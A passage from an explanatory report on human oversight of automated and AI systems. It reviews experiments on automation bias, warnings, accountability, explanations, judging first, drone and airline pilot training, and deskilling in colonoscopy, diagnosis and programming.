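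When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI stayed further from the fair mark. Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for the teachers' subjects, counties and other characteristics. The simple averages in the table differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. For lenient marks, the label made no detectable difference.

The label was a smaller problem than the teachers' tendency to stay close to whatever mark they saw. The original 5 was three points from the fair mark, and the teachers corrected only a little over half of that error even when a harsh mark came from a colleague. They corrected less of the error when the mark was lenient, whichever source it came from. Much of what looks like deference to AI may therefore be reluctance to overturn any existing judgement, and a supervisor would be just as reluctant to overturn a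 human assistant's.

The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain, but they don't suggest that people who are comfortable with technology will be better at overruling it. Teachers who rated the AI grader as more capable also tended to correct less of the harsh error, but they gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying their choice.

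Every mark in the experiment was wrong, so a teacher who habitually changed marks in the right direction would have scored well without being particularly good at spotting errors. This will matter when the researchers test the AI oversight training they are now developing. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* quotes Megalokonomou saying that the training must build "the habits to push back on AI". A good evaluation would also include many marks that teachers should leave unchanged.

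### Warnings

The easiest countermeasure is to tell people that the system makes mistakes. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave a strong version of this warning to 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. The students had learned about safe prescribing, but few had training in prescribing software. The researchers told them that the software's alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the alerts against an on-screen drug reference.

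Each student prescribed medicines for nine imaginary patients. Each patient's list included one medicine that would be dangerous for that patient. The software gave no alerts for three of the patients and correct alerts for another three. For the remaining three, it flagged a safe medicine instead of the dangerous one.

| Alerts | Missed the dangerous medicine | Withheld a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
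| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Although they had just been warned, the students overrode only about 36% of the false alerts, compared with 8% of the correct ones. They could tell the two apart to some extent (d′ of about 1.0), but they were very reluctant to override any alert (criterion of about 0.9).

Interruptions and longer patient histories made no measurable difference to these errors, which the students could make even when they weren't busy. The 2010 review of automation bias, however, gave competing demands on attention a central role.

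Every student got the warning, so the experiment can't show how many more errors they would have made without it. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of a warning in an experiment where participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI's recommendations. Some participants received only general information about the system, while others also learned that it could make errors. The warned participants checked the applicants' information more thoroughly and rated their own decisions as better.

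People who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants, but this may be because more conscientious people both check more and choose better. Extra checking does not always lead to better decisions, since some of the Berlin students opened every reading and still ordered the wrong repair. A warning seems able to make people check more, but this experiment doesn't establish that it makes them better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

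### Accountability

A common proposal is to make people answerable for the outcome. In *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, an article from the radiologists' society RSNA, Dratsch suggests that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can help reduce automation bias.

Kupfer and colleagues tested a mild form of accountability by reminding some participants that they were responsible for the hiring decision. The reminder did not increase checking, which surprised the researchers. In the earlier flight-simulator research they review, people did show less automation bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

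The difference may lie in how specific the responsibility was. People who expect to account for the accuracy of each decision have a reason to check it, but reading that they are responsible tells them little they did not already know. Real accountability could also shift the criterion the wrong way. If the charity disciplined its clerk for every wrong payment but never for refusing a valid claim, the clerk's safest course would be to refuse any doubtful claim.

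### Prompts, explanations and silence

Software can also interrupt people to make them think before they accept its output. In the flight simulator described earlier, displaying "Verify" beside each instruction didn't help. Prompts with more content may work better. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several on people using AI to plan and draft documents. Three of the five AI drafts contained planted errors, and the researchers counted the errors people accepted and the sound drafts they doubted.

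Prompts about the assumptions behind the AI's plan led to the most accurate judgements. "What if" prompts led to the least accurate, worse than having no prompts. People given both kinds fell in between. Most of the differences in how often people accepted faulty drafts could have been due to chance. The ranking still suggests that a prompt's content matters more than the interruption, and that a badly chosen prompt may be worse than none.

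Fuller explanations of an AI's advice can raise accuracy without improving people's judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared people who saw only an AI's overall advice with people who also saw an explanation and separate advice for each type of data. The AI was right 75% of the time.

| | Overall advice only | Advice by data type and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
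| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Decisions that relied on the AI appropriately | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| d′ for overriding | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| c for overriding | 0.31 | 0.56 |

The last two rows are calculated from the first two. The fuller display hardly changed people's ability to tell wrong advice from right, but it made them more reluctant to override. The overall result improved only because the AI was usually right. If the AI had been right half the time, the same change in behaviour would have brought almost no benefit.

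Explanations can be riskier for beginners. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

The AI can also withhold its recommendation when it is likely to be wrong, so that there is no bad advice to override. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* found that this reduced the harm from AI errors overall, but clinicians missed more of the conditions that patients had. They may have taken a missing recommendation as a sign that nothing was wrong. The charity's clerk could make the same mistake with a claim that the agent had left blank because it was unsure.

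### Judging first

Someone who writes down their own answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two. MIT reports that users who saw an AI's explanation before making their own diagnosis tended to become more deferential.

The order made less difference in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026). Seventy American doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources alone. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9% higher than those who answered first (p = 0.026).

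The researchers planted no errors, and the AI was usually right, so the trial mostly measured whether judging first makes people miss out on good advice. Judging first may do this slightly. The trial was not mainly a test of whether it protects people from bad advice.

In the trial, doctors who judged first gave the AI their answers along with the case. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. The AI appeared to be repeating the doctors' answers, which makes its agreement much weaker evidence that they were right. A clerk is more likely to get an independent second opinion by leaving their own verdict out of the request.

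*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on how doctors respond to bad advice. Forty-six doctors, nearly all fully trained, answered questions about skin conditions, then saw an AI's answer and the sources it cited. They rated whether each source supported the AI's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

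When a doctor's initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. Doctors who thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer almost always kept their own, while those who saw support in at least one source usually did not. In the table, a negative c means that the doctors were ready to follow the AI's advice.

| Doctor's view of the sources | Switched to the AI's right answer | Gave up own right answer | d′ | c |
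|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the AI | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 15 of 23 (65.2%) | 0.34 | −0.56 |
| None supported the AI | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 2 of 25 (8.0%) | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Doctors who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it in the sources, so the sources did not necessarily change their minds. Either way, committing to an answer first did not protect them once they believed the evidence supported the AI.

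In other cases, the doctors were too reluctant to change their answers. Without apparent support, they rejected two-thirds of the correct AI answers that would have fixed their mistakes. Based on the published counts, accepting every AI answer would have given them an accuracy of 87.5%, about five percentage points higher than they achieved. Although these doctors had judged each case first, they still needed to know when to keep their own answer.

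## Whether a supervisor must be able to do the task by hand

When a supervisor overrides an agent's recommendation, the agent still does the rest of the work. But if the agent stalls at claim 180, the charity's clerk has to take over. Some people think nobody can properly supervise a job they couldn't do themselves. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum article from July 2026, argues that human oversight stops being a safeguard once the overseer can no longer do the work unaided.

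Others see teaching manual skills as costly training for a job that no longer exists. Breaking Defense quotes an engineer at the helicopter maker Sikorsky as saying that a non-pilot, after 45 minutes of training, operated an automated helicopter for almost an hour. But test pilots were on board for safety, so someone could still have flown it by hand.

Manual skill could help a supervisor finish the job when the system fails, or notice errors while the system is still running. A clerk who has processed a thousand claims by hand might spot the Swiss francs even if the agent never stalls. People usually justify manual training by the first benefit, but most of the drone experiments tested something closer to the second.

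The need for someone who can take over depends on what happens if nobody does. According to Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026), military drones that lose contact may fly themselves to a safe area or land. A half-finished spreadsheet can usually wait until someone who knows the job is back at work, but an airliner in flight can't wait.

### A drone in a damaged building

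Researchers at Duke University tested whether people who supervise a drone benefit from learning to fly it manually. The university's *Experimental Overview* describes two tablet interfaces. The manual interface had two on-screen joysticks, one for height and turning and the other for sideways and forward movement. In the supervisory interface, the user placed points on a map and the drone flew between them by itself.

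One group trained on the manual interface and was tested on it. Another trained and was tested only on the supervisory interface. The third trained on both and was tested on the supervisory one. The plan was to recruit 36 people from the university, or about 12 per group. Pay rose with the length of training, from $25 for supervisory training to $40 for manual training and $50 for both.

The training had up to six parts, with short written tests and practice flights such as circling a barrel. Duke University's *Training Overview* marks the navigation and emergency handling parts as "NA" for the group that learned only supervisory control. The emergency lesson covered the limits of the drone's automation and how to spot obstacles with its camera.

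The test simulated an earthquake that had wrecked a nuclear reactor. Participants flew a real drone through a building to a control panel and read the reactor's status. They then heard an explosion, and the researchers changed the building so that the drone couldn't leave the way it had come. Participants had to work out what had changed and find another way out.

*The Impact of Skill-based Training Across Different Levels of Autonomy* (Kim, 2018) reports that people trained in both manual control and supervision did unexpectedly poorly. The researchers had expected manual training to make no difference on the way in and to help once the exit route changed. As expected, those trained only to supervise outperformed the manual group.

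In *The Impact of Different Levels of Autonomy and Training*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues analysed participants' strategies with a hidden Markov model. This statistical method infers from a person's sequence of actions which stage of the task they were in, and how likely they were to move from each stage to the next. People trained in both kinds of control were worse at choosing the right control action at the right time than people trained only to supervise. The supervisory interface also seemed to help people complete the mission, but that difference was not statistically significant.

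Kim concludes that extra training can degrade skills people already have. People who have learned two sets of controls may confuse them under pressure. But the participants who learned both sets had also been through the longest training and may have been tired. The groups were small, so a few weak participants could account for much of the result.

The people who had learned both methods did not get the joysticks back when the building changed, so the experiment does not show whether manual skill helps in a takeover. Manual training could help them only by making them better supervisors, and it apparently didn't. A test of taking over would have to let some of them switch to manual control when the building changed.

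At a 2018 workshop, Mary Cummings, one of the Duke researchers, described what seems to be the same experiment. According to the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), she said supervisory control helped in normal conditions and could slow people down after a simulated accident, but was still no worse than manual control. So manual control was not clearly better even after an accident, which is the usual reason given for teaching it.

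### Practice at searching and experience of flying

Another drone experiment, *The Impact of Increasing Autonomy on Training Requirements* (Cummings, Huang and colleagues, 2019), looked at errors by the automation itself. Participants looked for targets in a drone's images. At the lowest level of automation they searched the images themselves, and at the highest an algorithm showed them its best guess, which was occasionally wrong. Some participants first had hands-on training in the task's skills, while others skipped it.

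The training did not change how long people took to search. But novices who used the automated search after the training misclassified more targets, which Cummings and colleagues interpret as a sign of automation bias. More experienced operators made significantly fewer mistakes when the algorithm was wrong.

These results are compatible if a short course and long experience have different effects. The novices may have learned just enough to find searching tiring and to welcome the algorithm's help, while the experienced operators knew what a target should look like. This is a guess, and the operators may also have differed in other ways. In the mammogram experiment, too, the most experienced readers were the best at resisting wrong suggestions.

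*An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience* (Williams, 2012) compared 16 pilots with 16 people who had never flown. The pilots had between 73 and 3,000 hours in ordinary aircraft, and nobody in either group had flown a drone. Each person supervised a simulated drone for about 40 minutes. Half entered each change of direction and height themselves, and the rest watched the drone follow its route automatically.

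Four times during the flight, the engine failed or the drone began to drift off its heading. Participants only had to press a "recovery" button in response. Pilots and non-pilots did equally well on engine failures, but sound made a difference. A quarter of the people with neither an audible alarm nor engine noise took more than five seconds to respond, compared with none of those who had both.

The drone's heading turned red once it had drifted 10 degrees. Three of the eight pilots who had no audible alarm pressed the button before it turned red. None of the non-pilots did, nor did any of the pilots who were expecting an alarm. Some people in both groups had evidently noticed the drift but held the cursor over the button until the warning came.

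Williams reports this as a significant difference between the four combinations of experience and sound (p = 0.019). Comparing all the pilots with all the non-pilots gives much weaker evidence, because a difference of three out of 16 against none out of 16 would happen by chance fairly often (p ≈ 0.23).

The steering results are clearer. The drone started three degrees off course, enough to miss its next waypoint by about 0.8 miles. Every pilot who was steering corrected this, but several non-pilots did not. The screen showed the drone's distance from its path, so the non-pilots could probably see the problem. They may not have thought it was theirs to fix, or may have had looser standards for good flying. Flying experience may teach people what to care about as well as what to look for, although Williams points out that people who become pilots might differ in personality to begin with.

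### How the Air Force trains drone pilots

The US Air Force has had to decide how much flying a drone pilot needs to learn. For about a decade it took drone pilots from other aircraft, but in 2008 it was running short of pilots. It began testing a course for officers who had never been pilots, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Putting the Pilot in the RPAs* (2010) describes.

Standard pilot training took about a year. The new course for drone pilots was meant to take about five months, including just over 18 hours of flying in small aircraft and 36 missions in a simulator of a training plane. After two classes, the Air Force raised the flying time to 37 hours to improve students' three-dimensional awareness of their surroundings. The course grew to about six months, followed by several months of training on the drone itself. For the first eight graduates, the drone training included 16 simulator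 sessions and nine flights with a Predator.

All the students were passing, though the officer in charge of the syllabus described feedback on them as mixed. The decision to double the flying time was based on experienced pilots' judgement of what the students lacked. That judgement may well have been right, but the Air Force was not comparing the course with one that had no flying.

The benefit of flying experience may level off after 150 to 200 hours. Aviation Today (2005) cites Air Force research in which that many flight hours were enough for most pilots to learn basic Predator manoeuvres and landings. More experienced pilots did not do significantly better in the simulator. They might even have habits to unlearn, such as relying on the feel of the aircraft and on peripheral vision when landing.

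In 2014, an Air Force squadron compared students from the drone-only course with students from traditional pilot training. Shephard Media's *AUVSI 2014* (2014) reports that the drone-only students needed more check rides (flights with an examiner). An officer presenting the results called a private pilot licence "a necessary foundation".

That is evidence that flying experience helped people get through the training, but weaker evidence that they needed it, since extra check rides may cost much less than a year of pilot training. The check rides also measure how well students met the Air Force's standards for pilots, which came from manned flight.

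The officer was based where the Air Force trained crews to launch and land drones, the part of the job most like ordinary flying. Most drone pilots didn't launch or land them. Air & Space Forces Magazine says the drone course could be so much shorter partly because its graduates flew the drone only over the target area, while another operator handled take-off and landing.

Other organisations could divide the work in the same way. If the charity had five clerks, it could teach two to process claims by hand and call one of those two when the agent stalled. If each could be reached on 80% of evenings, independently of the other, at least one would be available on 96% of evenings (1 − 0.2²). This would not help clerks notice errors, because each has to notice the errors in the workbook they are approving.

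The US Army never used pilots to fly its drones. Matwick's *AF RPA Training* (2017) explains that the Army's programme grew out of small remote-controlled drones and trained enlisted soldiers as operators. By 2017 the Army and the Air Force were flying similar aircraft from the same manufacturer in the same airspace. Matwick, an Air Force officer who had flown both fighters and drones, attributes most of the difference in training to the services' cultures and argues that the Air Force could train its drone pilots faster.

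The Army's example shows that people who have never been pilots can do this work, but not whether they do it as well as pilots, because the two services chose different people and gave them different missions.

The Air Force later moved away from the pilot model too. Air Education and Training Command, which runs the training, said the course had borrowed its instrument-flying lessons from pilot training and taught them in more depth than drone pilots needed. Hawkins describes the replacement in *RPA Training Next transforms pipeline to competency-based construct*. Students still used the training-plane simulator, but it now had chat windows and moving maps, because drone pilots must follow several streams of information at once. They also spent four weeks, instead of four days, training alongside the drone's camera operator. The whole process, including training on a particular drone, was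 expected to take about a year.

Companies that run self-driving taxis face the same choice with less guidance. Axios reports that no US regulations set qualifications for the people who assist these cars remotely. Waymo says its remote staff must have a driving licence and retrain every six months. In one incident, a Waymo operator told a car to turn left at a light that looked yellow on the video feed but had already turned red. The operator needed a habit of allowing for the delay in the video, which ordinary driving doesn't teach.

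### What airline pilots forget

Someone who could once do a job by hand may lose the ability after years of supervising. Airline pilots are the best-studied example, and they lose some skills faster than others.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. They could mostly still read the instruments and fly by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

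Pilots whose minds wandered from the flight more often while the automation was on tended to do worse on these mental tasks. Staying engaged may therefore help pilots keep the skill, although more conscientious pilots might both pay closer attention and do better on the tasks. The researchers also had no scores from earlier in the pilots' careers, so some pilots may never have fully had the skill they seem to have lost.

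A larger experiment found that manual flying skills suffer too. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly a runway approach by hand in a simulator, using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did.

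The two findings are compatible, because a pilot can fly less precisely than before and still land safely. Losing track of the situation is probably the greater danger for someone who has to take over, since a pilot can correct slightly clumsy handling but may correct in the wrong direction if they are wrong about where they are. This also fits the gaps that Sarter and Woods found in the 1990s in pilots' understanding of their automation.

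The charity's clerk would probably remember how to convert francs to euros after a year without doing it. The clerk would find it harder to work out which of the first 180 claims the agent had finished and which it had left half-entered. Practising whole claims from scratch would not prepare the clerk for that, so a useful drill would start from a workbook the agent had abandoned partway through.

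### Colonoscopies before and after AI

Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues asked whether doctors used to this help became worse at finding adenomas without it, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025).

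Researchers studied four clinics in Poland that introduced AI for colonoscopies at the end of 2021 and then used it for some examinations but not others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

| Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
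|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 226 of 795 (28.4%) |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 145 of 648 (22.4%) |
| With AI, after its introduction | 186 of 734 (25.3%) |

The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall (p = 0.009), which remained after the researchers adjusted for several differences between patients and doctors.

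But the clinics did not randomly assign patients to the before and after groups, so something other than the doctors' skill may have changed. The last row of the table is a reason to suspect this. Doctors using AI found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than the same clinics had found without it a few months earlier, although AI usually raises detection. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. The doctors may also have been searching less carefully in every examination, with or without AI.

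If the fall was real, three months is also a very short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may still have had the ability but stopped using it fully, for example by waiting for a marker to appear even when the AI was off. If so, they might recover after a few weeks without the AI, whereas doctors who had lost the skill would need retraining. Following the same doctors through such a break could show which had happened.

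The studies of pilots and endoscopists measured how well people worked with the automation off, so they don't show how losing skill affects supervision. Someone might get worse at working without automation and still be good at noticing when it is wrong, though the results for experienced mammogram readers and image searchers suggest that the two abilities are related.

### Learning the job with AI from the start

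People who start a job today may never do it without AI, so they have no existing skill to lose. For them, the question is whether they can learn the skill at all while AI helps them.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, taught medical novices to diagnose lung cancer from scans of real patients. An AI estimated the probability of cancer and listed six features that explained its estimate. The researchers randomly assigned each novice to have this help while learning to diagnose, while practising afterwards, at both stages or at neither.

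| AI during training | AI during practice | Cases diagnosed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68% |
| Yes | No | 71% |
| No | Yes | 75% |
| Yes | Yes | 81% |

The second row measures learning, because those novices diagnosed the cases without AI. They did about 3 points better than people who had never had it (p < 0.05), but the gain came from fewer false alarms. The share of real cancers they caught fell by about 5 points, though this was less certain (p < 0.10). They may have partly learned to be more reluctant to diagnose cancer.

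Training with the AI also seems to have helped people supervise it. When the AI was right, novices who had trained with it rejected its answer 16% of the time, compared with 23% for those who met it only in practice. When it was wrong, the two groups rejected its answer about equally often, 65% and 67% of the time respectively. These rates give a signal-detection d′ of about 1.4 for the group that trained with the AI and 1.2 for the other, both high compared with most groups in the studies of overriding. But we can infer from the same figures that the AI was right in roughly 80–85% of cases, so even the best group did no better than it would have by accepting every answer.

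In a second experiment, one group practised on 30 cases, with the AI for the first 15 and without it for the rest. On the last 15 cases, these novices were 10 points more accurate than people who had practised without AI throughout. They caught more cancers and their cancer diagnoses were more often right, so they had not simply become more willing to diagnose cancer. This shows that using an AI assistant can make novices better at judging without it. The experiments on debate and fact-checking did not include this comparison.

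The unaided cases followed soon after the assisted ones, so the gain might not last. The AI may also have helped mainly by supplying answers that were usually right. He et al. make a similar point, comparing the novices to algorithms learning from labelled data. Neither experiment included a group that practised with an expert's correct answers, and such a group might have learned just as much.

Colleagues who learn from the same AI may also pick up the same blind spots, which makes second opinions less useful. If three people are each right 81% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of them will be right about 91% of the time (0.81³ + 3 × 0.81² × 0.19). He et al. used their results to simulate committees of three. Committees scored about 2 points below the accuracy expected from unrelated mistakes when their members had AI at both stages, 6 points below when they had none,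 and 7 points below when they had it only in training. Training with AI therefore did not by itself make people's errors more varied, though the difference between 6 and 7 points is small.

Novices seem to learn less when automation does part of the task. In *Implications for automation assistance in unmanned aerial system operator training*, Blitch taught novices basic manoeuvres in a Predator simulator and gave half of them automated help with some of the manoeuvres. That half then did worse on a landing that neither group had practised.

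Programmers who learn with AI face a similar problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used a particular library of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. They all completed two short exercises with the library, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write the code for them. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

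The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the others averaged 67% (p = 0.01). The AI group finished the exercises about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, the part of the quiz closest to supervision. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the exercises and had to solve them alone, which probably taught them some of what those questions tested.

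The AI users might have caught up with more practice. Still, the result is a concern for anyone who expects to learn a subject by supervising an agent working in it. Programmers who knew Python better fixed more silent defects, so people who learn less about the code as they work are likely to be worse at checking it.

The difference from the lung-cancer experiments may come from how much the AI left people to do. The novices had to look at each scan and reach their own diagnosis even when they had the AI's estimate, while the programmers could hand over the whole exercise. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain ideas, or had it write code and then questioned it until they understood the result, scored about as well on average as those who worked without AI. Those who mostly delegated the work scored below 40%. The groups were small and the programmers chose how to use the assistant,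 so the more curious ones might have scored higher anyway.
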